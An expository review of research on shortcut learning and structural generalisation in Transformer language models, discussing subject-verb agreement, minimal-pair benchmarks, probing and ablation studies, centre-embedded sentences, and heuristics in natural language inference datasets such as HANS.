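# Shortcut learning and structural generalisation in Transformer language models

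## What a shortcut is and how it differs from a structural rule

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system gets right answers using a rule that works only as long as some incidental cue matches the right answer. Language has many such cues. For example, the noun closest to an English verb is usually its subject, and a sentence that repeats most of another sentence's words often follows from it. A program that relies on these cues can be right in many cases while ignoring sentence structure. Linguists and computer scientists have built tests in which the cue and the structure lead to different answers, and they have run many of these tests on language models.

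A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Engineers train it by next-word prediction, in which an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's internal numbers, the parameters, so that the word that really came next gets a little more probability. Some models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learned to fill in blanked-out words instead. Nobody tells either kind of model what a subject or a clause is.

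Nearly all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in a layer is attention. For each word *i*, the layer computes a weight α<sub>ij</sub> for every word *j* in view, then forms the weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, where v<sub>j</sub> carries information about word *j*. The weights depend on the words themselves, so information about a subject can reach its verb even when a dozen words separate them. The sentence's tree (the nesting of phrases inside clauses) is not built into the design, so a Transformer that follows it must have learned to do so in training.

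Training often has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts words in a large general body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers typically test the fine-tuned model on a random slice of the same set of examples, which does not necessarily show how well it generalises within the task.

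### Shortcuts, memorisation and plain error

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

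Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training pictures, such as calling every picture with a white pixel a star. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on new pictures of the same kind; memorising the answers is the extreme case. A shortcut works on both, and fails only when the pictures change so that its cue no longer indicates the right answer. The intended rule, which here is to classify by shape, works on the changed pictures too.

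Test items are of the same kind as the training items, or in-distribution, if P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) = P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y), where P(X, Y) is the probability of meeting input X together with right answer Y. If the two probabilities differ, the test items are out-of-distribution. Du, He and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that the accuracy of BERT's base version on language-understanding tasks dropped by more than 20% from in-distribution to out-of-distribution tests. The cues they list are simple, such as a negation word like "never" taken as a sign of contradiction, or word overlap between a question and a passage taken as a sign of the answer. A shortcut that relies on word order, overlap, nearness, frequency or sentence pattern is called a surface heuristic.

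People decide which rule counts as intended. A bird-watcher might want a program to classify birds by habitat, which would make the water in the background relevant. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) therefore starts its definition by fixing a task and the features relevant to it. It calls a correlation between any other feature and the answer spurious, and calls it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. Under this definition, a spurious correlation can hold in every training example, in which case the training data contain no evidence against the shortcut.

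### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English yes/no questions are one example, which *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) used to study neural networks. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (the helping verb, here "can") to the front. A learner could describe that move with a linear rule, which uses word order and moves the first auxiliary, or a hierarchical rule, which uses the sentence's tree structure and moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

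| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus can giggle. | Can my walrus giggle? | Can my walrus giggle? |
| The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep. | Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep? | Can the newt confuse my yak who will sleep? |
| My walrus that will eat can giggle. | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |

Suppose the training questions are all like those in the top two rows. This training data is ambiguous because both rules always give the same answer. A model could score 100% on thousands of new sentences of these types, and the score wouldn't show which rule it had learned. The two rules give different answers only for the sentence about the walrus that will eat.

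In most later tests, the experimenter likewise finds two rules that agree on the training data, builds items on which they disagree, and checks which rule the model's answers match. Structural generalisation means applying a rule about the structure of the input to structures absent from training. Hupkes and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for producing or recognising grammatical forms, and use "compositional generalisation" for assigning the right meaning to new combinations. Both senses of structural generalisation raise the same difficulty about evidence.

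A model may answer wrongly because the type of sentence is unfamiliar, so a wrong answer does not prove that it uses a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues guarded against this by having their networks copy such sentences in training without turning them into questions. Even a right answer rules out only the shortcuts that would have given a wrong one. For instance, "move the last auxiliary" gives the right answer for the sentence about the hungry walrus, so the sentence about the newt and the yak is needed to rule it out. Geirhos and colleagues cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning that was designed to prevent shortcuts but contained more of them than its designers had expected. They advise crediting a network with a high-level ability only when no shortcut would explain the result equally well, though they add that networks can acquire such abilities.

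### Inductive bias

When the data fit both rules, whatever makes a learner settle on one over the other is its inductive bias. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* with an invented word. Somebody points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". A learner inclined towards shape will take "blick" to mean a triangle, and one inclined towards colour will take it to mean a blue thing. An inductive bias can exclude some rules entirely, or it can be a mild preference that a handful of examples would overturn.

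Geirhos and colleagues trace a neural network's bias to its architecture, training data, optimisation procedure and loss function, which is the formula that scores errors during training. The stars and moons example shows the effect of architecture. Their network had separate connections for each spot in the picture, so it could use location as a shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the picture, could not have done so.

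Several of these influences push towards shortcuts. Gradient descent is biased towards simple functions, and the most common classification loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the relevant feature is noisier than the incidental one, the incidental one predicts better on the available data. *Navigating Shortcuts* also describes how a very large network can rely on the incidental feature for most of the data and memorise the training examples that contradict it, so it does not learn the rule from them.

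### The poverty of the stimulus

Long before Transformers existed, the linguist Noam Chomsky used the same two rules for forming questions to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of what grammars look like. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, in steps. A child has to pick the right generalisation h<sub>0</sub> from a set of candidates H = {h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub>}. The speech the child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it leaves most of the candidates possible. Yet children reliably arrive at h<sub>0</sub>. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do that from such input. Therefore, children bring language-specific biases to learning.

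The facts about questions fit the argument fairly well. Sentences that separate the two rules make up less than 0.1% of child-directed speech (what adults say to children) by an earlier count that Yang and colleagues cite, and 0.22% by their own. Yet children of about four and a half or older consistently apply the hierarchical rule. However, 0.1% of a million sentences is still a thousand, and some critics argue that children do hear sentences that separate the rules.

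Strong nativists hold that children never consider linear rules. Empiricists reply that a learner with good general-purpose methods can get more from the input than it appears to offer. The dispute depends largely on the difference between direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction itself, and indirect evidence from related constructions. In "the walruses that the newt does confuse do giggle", the second auxiliary is "do" because it agrees with the distant "walruses" and not with the nearer "newt". The sentence is not a question, so it is indirect evidence about how questions are formed, but it suggests that English rules follow the syntactic tree. In work by Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), a learner given both a hierarchical and a linear way of representing language selected the hierarchical one. This is evidence against an inborn ban on linear rules, but weaker evidence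 against inborn structure, because the learner was given the hierarchical representation from the start.

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) explains that testing the empiricist answer requires a general-purpose learner that comes to favour linguistic constraints without any inborn bias specific to language. A Transformer is a candidate, provided its training data is realistic. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child experiences less than 100 million words by age five, whereas most language models train on billions. Success with a child's amount of data would show that language-specific biases are not strictly necessary, though children might still have them. Failure would be even harder to interpret, since a text-only network differs from a child in so many other ways.

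Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that the success of language models so far does not refute innate biases, but does count against the idea that these biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. They think soft preferences from several sources could be enough. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives a further argument for nativism, which is that hierarchical structure is part of the best explanation of almost every language linguists have studied closely. This suggests that people are born favouring it. A model that learned English questions from a modest amount of text would not undermine this argument, because the argument concerns why languages resemble one another. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) describes a method for distilling a theory of formal grammar into a neural network, which lets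 researchers use language models to test nativist ideas too.

### Representing a structure, finding it and using it

People who ask whether Transformers "can do" syntax may be asking whether the architecture can represent syntactic structure, whether training finds parameters that represent it, or whether the trained model uses it reliably, even when a cue favours a different answer. A positive answer to one of these questions does not imply a positive answer to the next.

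A problem from outside language shows that a Transformer can be able to represent a solution without training finding it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of working out which points in a network of links have a path between them. It proves that a simplified Transformer with L layers can solve this task for networks with a diameter of up to 3<sup>L</sup>. The diameter is the number of links between the two points furthest apart, so three layers can handle up to 27 links. Whether the model learns the algorithm depends on its training examples. It does if most of them are within this limit, but networks above the limit push it towards a heuristic that counts how many links each point has. Standard Transformers also learned the exact algorithm when their training data was restricted to networks they could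 handle.

More data of the right kind will not always help. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that Transformers cannot learn parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) once the strings are long enough. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, but a randomly initialised Transformer almost surely has many inputs on which no single flip changes its output. *Mind The Gap* (2025) notes that ordinary training often fails to find a good solution even where researchers can construct one by hand. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of what the architecture can compute in principle, still lists the link to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge.

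The gap between having a feature and using it matters most for language, and Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured it directly in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and included the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned every model on 20 classification tasks, each of which could be solved using either a linguistic or a surface feature. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features.

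Unambiguous control tasks confirmed that most of the models could detect most of the features. When the training data was ambiguous, however, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words favoured the linguistic feature with any consistency, and even that model often used the surface one. Warstadt and colleagues then added a few training examples that contradicted the surface rule. The billion-word models switched to the linguistic rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. Among the surface features, the models relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case but made little use of sentence length.

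McCoy and colleagues found something similar in 2018 in older, recurrent networks, many of which encoded the main auxiliary but still moved the first one. Models have since grown much larger. Futrell and Mahowald write that today's language models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", citing both behavioural tests and experiments that alter a model's internal states. They acknowledge that the models' implicit analyses of sentences can be wrong and do not always generalise as a person's would.

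## Finding the subject of a verb when other nouns intervene

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, however many other nouns come between them. A heuristic that matches each verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form only when that noun differs in number from the main noun, as "cabinet" does here. Linguists call such a noun an attractor.

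Linzen and colleagues used this disagreement to test neural networks in 2016. The method is to give a network the part of a sentence before the verb and compare the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms. Their networks were LSTMs, a recurrent design that reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before Transformers. The LSTMs learned to predict whether English verbs were singular or plural, and many researchers then repeated the test on other languages and on Transformers.

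GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, passes most of the time. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that it gave the correct verb more probability in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular subject. People score 85% on this task. Futrell and Mahowald also held the verb fixed and changed the subject. "Is" was always more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more probable after a plural subject 95% of the time. The subject therefore nearly always shifts GPT-2's prediction in the right direction, but in about a fifth of the singular sentences something else outweighs it, perhaps the attractor or a general preference for "are".

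Counting word sequences is not enough to do this. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so it needs n to be at least 5 to connect "keys" with "are". For any fixed n, a tester can add enough words between the two that "keys" is no longer among the words the model uses.

### Minimal pairs and what probability measures

The right and wrong versions of the sentence about the keys form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is a widely used English collection. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, one set for each point of grammar, grouped into 12 broader categories. A program generated the sentences, and English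 speakers then checked them. Warstadt and colleagues, who released BLiMP in 2020, reported that the speakers' combined judgements matched the intended answers 96.4% of the time.

Word frequency, length and plausibility all affect the probability a model gives a sentence, so we can't test its grasp of grammar by checking whether it gives grammatical sentences a high probability and ungrammatical ones a low probability. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup> and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. A minimal pair holds most of these factors constant.

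Some linguists doubt that even a well-controlled comparison measures grammar. The objection goes back to Chomsky, who argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, but that a statistical model would rule out both as equally remote because neither had ever occurred in English. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, accept that models assign probabilities to strings but deny that grammaticality is a matter of word-to-word probability. Wang found some experimental support for the objection in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, which measured surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The test sentences had centre-embedding, where a clause inside another clause separates a subject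 from its verb. Surprisal distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences but did not reproduce native speakers' categorical judgements.

I don't

 think this result counts for much, because people's judgements are graded too. Futrell and Mahowald point out that frequency, length, memory limits and plausibility affect human ratings of sentences as well as model probabilities. Murphy and colleagues themselves fault a model for missing the middle of the acceptability scale. A more serious problem is that some minimal pairs are easy to solve without grammar. A simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, which does not explicitly control for how often word sequences occur. To interpret a score, one needs to know how many of the items a surface rule would get right.

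### Four surface rules for French

*Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2021) examines agreement between past participles and their objects in French. (ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching patterns.) In "les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées" ("the offers that the directors have accepted"), the participle "acceptées" is plural because its object, "offres", is plural and comes before it. The participle is never next to the noun that determines its form, so the task looks harder than English subject-verb agreement.

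Li and colleagues trained LSTMs and 16-layer Transformers on about 80 million words of French Wikipedia and tested them on 68,497 sentences from a corpus of French books. The Transformers chose correctly between singular and plural 93.5% of the time and the LSTMs 80.8%. They also tested four rules that ignore sentence structure. The best rule, agreeing with the last noun before the participle, scored 88.6%, which beat the LSTMs and came within five points of the Transformers. Agreeing with the first noun in the sentence scored 69.5%, with the last word that shows number 60.3%, and with whichever number was more common among the preceding words 70.0%.

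Grouping the sentences by how many of the four rules give the right answer reveals a large difference between easy and hard sentences that the overall score obscures. The last column comes from a control in which Li and colleagues shuffled the words before the participle.

| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
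| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

When all four heuristics fail, the LSTMs do worse than chance, as expected if they had learned something like those heuristics. The Transformers are still right 74.1% of the time, and they need the words to do it, which is good evidence that they learned more than these four heuristics. But their error rate rises from 1% to about 26% as the surface cues become misleading, so the cues affect them too.

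Replacing the words to make grammatical nonsense barely changed the Transformers' accuracy (92.6%), so they weren't relying on which words tend to occur together. Swapping singulars and plurals lowered accuracy to 81.3%. Singular participles are more common in French, and the Transformers were already better at them in the original sentences (98.9%, against 83.5% for plurals), so frequency is one of the cues they use.

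The experiment fails to rule out at least one linear rule. Li and colleagues mention that they could have included a more specialised heuristic, agreement with the noun just before the relative pronoun "que". This rule gives the correct plural participle in "le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the number of offers that the director has accepted"), even though the first and last nouns are both singular. It would also fail if the words were shuffled, so the shuffled test can't be used to distinguish it from real knowledge of relative clauses.

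### What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to see what information they hold. *On the Potential for Maximising Minimal Means in Transformer Language Models* (Salhan, 2023) analyses probing results from Davis and colleagues, who studied five 12-layer Transformers. For each layer, they trained a probe to label every word as correct or as an error, using 1,936 sentences with agreement mistakes made by learners of English. They then ran the probes on sentences such as "The cat that chases the mouse runs" and the ungrammatical version with "run".

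Each probe was scored by F1, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged words that were errors and R is the share of errors that the probe flagged. A baseline that flags every verb would score 0.43 on average. Probes on ELECTRA were nearly perfect for every type of sentence, and probes on BERT did well on most. RoBERTa's scores fell in several constructions with relative clauses or joined verb phrases. XLNet's scores were mostly near or below the baseline, and GPT-2's were always below it. Salhan concludes that Transformers have a limited ability to generalise structure and that attractors disturb them more than they disturb people.

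The results don't support so broad a conclusion. GPT-2's probes failed even on sentences like "John laughs", which have no attractor, and GPT-2 usually gives the right verb more probability when tested directly. The failure probably has more to do with GPT-2's training task. GPT-2 uses its activations at a verb to predict the next word, which requires little information about whether the verb was correct. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network had swapped in, which is almost the probe's task, and Salhan suggests this as a reason for its high scores. Salhan also notes that the F1 scores are not directly comparable with the human accuracy of 82% to 88% on long-distance agreement.

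A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but the model may never use it. The probe may instead have picked up something correlated with that information, such as meaning, although *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that syntax and meaning have different profiles across a model's layers and that researchers can partly separate the two. An unsuccessful probe shows even less, since another classifier or training set might have found the information.

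### Switching off the units that respond to grammar

To find out whether a model uses something, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this with seven models of between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. They started with one of BLiMP's 67 sets, split it into halves of 500 pairs, and ran the first half through the model. For every unit (one number in the vector that a layer outputs) they recorded the size of its activation at the last word of each sentence. They then compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-statistic,

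t = (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>) / √(s<sub>1</sub>²/n<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>²/n<sub>2</sub>),

where m is the average activation size for one kind of sentence, s² its variance and n the number of sentences. The 1% of units with the highest t were the candidates. Finally, they set those units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the other 500 pairs.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, while zeroing a random 1% of units lowered it by 1.68. The effect ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral to 0.76 in DeepSeek. When the selection was repeated on the second half of a set, 63% to 95% of the chosen units were the same, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Different kinds of agreement also shared units. Pairs of sets on agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average,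 and pairs on subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Sets on quantifiers shared hardly any. The pattern for agreement also appeared in Russian and Chinese.

So at least some of these models have components that contribute to agreement in general. We can't tell from this which rule the components follow, because switching off units that matched verbs to the nearest noun would also lower accuracy on many pairs. The modest average drop in accuracy suggests that other parts of the model do much of the computation, or that other units can take over when these are switched off.

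An earlier experiment by Finlayson and colleagues in 2021, which Salhan describes, changed something more specific. They took the ratio

y = P(wrong verb form) / P(right verb form),

which is below 1 when the model favours the right form. Changing the subject from "author" to "authors" makes the originally wrong form right, and the change in y measures the total effect of the subject's number. Next they left the sentence alone and gave one internal component the value it would have had with the other subject. If y changed, that component carried some of the effect. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the layers involved differed between agreement with an adjacent subject and agreement across intervening words. In XLNet they were similar. This is closer to the question of intervening nouns, and it suggests that two Transformers can handle the same sentences in different ways.

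### Understanding nested sentences

Agreement requires a model to find one noun, whereas centre-embedded sentences require it to pair several nouns and verbs in reverse order, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) tested this with minimal pairs, such as the correct "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" and the incorrect "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted", for which chance accuracy is 50%. A model could pass by associating "artist" with "painted", since the two words are adjacent in the correct version. A harder version separates them with "who lived long ago", but the association remains.

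CenterBench removes the help that models get from word associations. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses, half of them plausible and half implausible. They made the implausible ones by giving each noun a verb suited to another noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Each noun has six questions, for a total of 9,720. The easy questions ask who did what, the medium ones ask how many entities the sentence contains or what "the entity that was chased" did, and the hard ones ask about causes and consequences.

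They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and then versions that reason in writing before they answer. The table shows scores on the easy questions, with the score for plausible sentences first in each cell.

| Model | 1 embedded clause | 3 embedded clauses | 6 embedded clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 99.2% / 95.4% | 84.1% / 66.9% | 80.9% / 43.0% |
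| Claude, reasoning | 100.0% / 99.2% | 97.9% / 93.4% | 94.6% / 91.9% |
| Gemini | 97.2% / 98.3% | 81.7% / 54.2% | 54.6% / 32.7% |
| Gemini, reasoning | 80.0% / 88.3% | 87.1% / 83.4% | 79.1% / 69.0% |
| DeepSeek | 99.6% / 95.3% | 68.4% / 48.9% | 45.6% / 20.1% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 98.4% / 99.2% | 95.0% / 90.9% | 89.5% / 68.8% |

Without reasoning, all three models depend more on plausibility as the sentences get deeper. Reasoning nearly closes the gap for Claude but leaves DeepSeek with a gap of about 20 points at the greatest depth. Some of the written reasoning relies on plausibility. In one sentence a bicycle "orbited" an ambulance, but Gemini chose "cycled around" as the bicycle's action because it made more sense.

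Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, but averaging their results over all depths and all three difficulty levels gives a gap of only about 8 points, nearly all of it from the easy questions. For questions about consequences, the models did slightly better on the implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%).

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that analysed structure would do equally well on both versions, so any gap must come from shortcuts. This is too strict, because someone who parses a sentence correctly can still use plausibility as a check, and will make fewer mistakes when it agrees with the parse. Guessing among the seven nouns in the deepest implausible sentences would also be right at most about one time in six. Claude's 43% on these sentences is well above that rate, but DeepSeek's 20% is not.

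Another problem is that the implausible sentences in the published examples have more multi-word verbs, such as "delivered mail to", which make consecutive verbs harder to separate. The paper reports a hand check of the automatic scoring, with corrections, for the whole plausible half but not for the implausible half. Some of the reasoning models' "errors" are debatable. For "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", the models counted four entities, including the case, while the answer key has three. The human comparison used one sentence per version at each of four depths, with three people per sentence, which is far too little data to show that people lack the models' pattern.

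### Results from stronger models

*Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that GPT-4 stayed accurate with three or four levels of embedding, unlike people and the other models tested, but it did not control for plausibility. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, on seven difficult structures. On sentences with two embedded clauses, o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98%, while people scored 32.3%. The people had a harder task because they saw each word for 400 milliseconds and had five seconds to answer.

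The 98% is less informative than it looks, because every question was about the innermost clause. For example, the question after "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" is "Who did the student like?" A model could answer correctly by matching the first verb with the nearest noun and taking the noun before that as its object, without working out who called or who sat. CenterBench tests the whole structure better because it has questions about every noun, but the models tested on it are from 2025 or earlier, and the leading companies have since released much stronger ones.

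GPT-5 did much worse on garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong analysis that later words overturn. It scored 46.8% with low reasoning effort. High effort raised its scores on the four types by 29 to 55 points. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested sentences mainly tax working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas garden-path sentences require discarding an interpretation. Some of the expected answers are questionable, though. For "The policeman saw the lights were off", the expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is no.

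### Do large models represent structure?

Murphy and colleagues think that language models do not represent the fundamental principles of linguistic structure. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, and repeated each one three times. The model accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" as grammatical, although it has three subjects and only two verbs. It also accepted a string of six invented words that had one noun too many. The string was modelled on "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model produced a strange but grammatical one. The researchers conclude that it cannot cleanly separate meaning from structure.

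The last failure is stronger evidence than the others, because the instruction was clear and most people could follow it. English readers often overlook the missing verb in sentences like the one about the doctor, so accepting it doesn't distinguish the model from a person who knows English. In a list of 16 sentences, the model correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of those three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that they have no human scores, and that the model's bad tree diagrams may reflect trouble with drawing.

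Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the argument from tree diagrams absurd. Lupyan's five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a parse tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. On this view, use is what matters. Lupyan adds that base models, which have had only pretraining, seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, even though their surprisal distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They gain this ability after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions that contains no grammaticality judgements. This suggests that explicit judgement is a separate skill, which a model could lack even if its predictions follow the grammar.

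That is a good reply to the tree diagrams, but it doesn't answer everything. Lupyan reports an informal test in which GPT-5 was as good as adults at writing grammatical but meaningless sentences. Murphy and colleagues had asked for ungrammatical sentences, and the wrong answers they got were grammatical but meaningless, so the same output would pass Lupyan's test and fail theirs. Fluent conversation is also weak evidence about structure, because shortcuts and structural rules usually agree on ordinary sentences.

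In their April 2026 reply to commentators, Futrell and Mahowald criticise a more general argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman": models learn from strings of words, and simple string statistics can't capture grammar, so models can't capture grammar. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a probabilistic grammar can be hierarchical and a learner can infer hidden structure from strings. This refutes the claim that language models are incapable of syntax in principle, but only experiments can show what a particular model has learned.

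Futrell and Mahowald also tried a version of the invented-word prompt on newer models and found the answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it depended on how the invented verb arranged its subject and object. However, the string they print has five words, while Murphy and colleagues' has six, and they say they don't generally endorse one-off prompts. They suggest that a model may use a different system for questions about grammar than for ordinary text. If so, the answer to such a question, good or bad, is a poor guide to how the model handles grammar in ordinary text.

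Their better evidence includes work on small models whose training data never separated a verb from its subject. Together with Li and colleagues' results, it supports their claim that models do not rely "purely" on shallow heuristics, though models could still rely on them heavily. The French Transformers lost 25 points when surface cues were misleading, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 38 on deeply nested sentences when plausibility was no longer a useful cue. Neither side has measured how much the strongest current models still rely on such heuristics. That would require testing them on every clause of deeply nested, implausible sentences and making a proper comparison with humans.

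## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Natural language inference tests whether a model can work out what a whole sentence implies. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. The correct label can depend heavily on grammar. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", although both hypotheses use only words from the premise.

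Much of the research uses two English collections of sentence pairs, SNLI (about 550,000) and MNLI (about 430,000, from several genres). For both, online workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. This produced a lot of data quickly but also left clues to the labels.

### Guessing without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to label sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

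The workers often contradicted a premise by using "no", "nobody" or "nothing". To write an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. SNLI's instructions probably encouraged these habits, since the sample answers for "Two dogs are running through a field" included "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one.

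In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always predicting the most common label, with the widest margins on SNLI and MNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences.

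A model that sees both sentences may not use a clue just because the data contains it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. So the models probably benefited from the clues, but they must also have used the premises, because a model with only the classifier's clues would have got nearly all the hard pairs wrong.

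Deleting the easy pairs from the training data is not a good solution. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn to treat it as a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

### The three heuristics in HANS

A model can also take a shortcut that uses both sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed three heuristics that a model might learn from MNLI and introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set on which all three fail.

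| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

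Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. The constituent heuristic refers to the sentence's tree, so a model could parse "If the artist slept, the actor ran" perfectly and still wrongly conclude that the artist slept, because it ignores what "if" means. A model can therefore follow the structure of a sentence and still rely on a shortcut.

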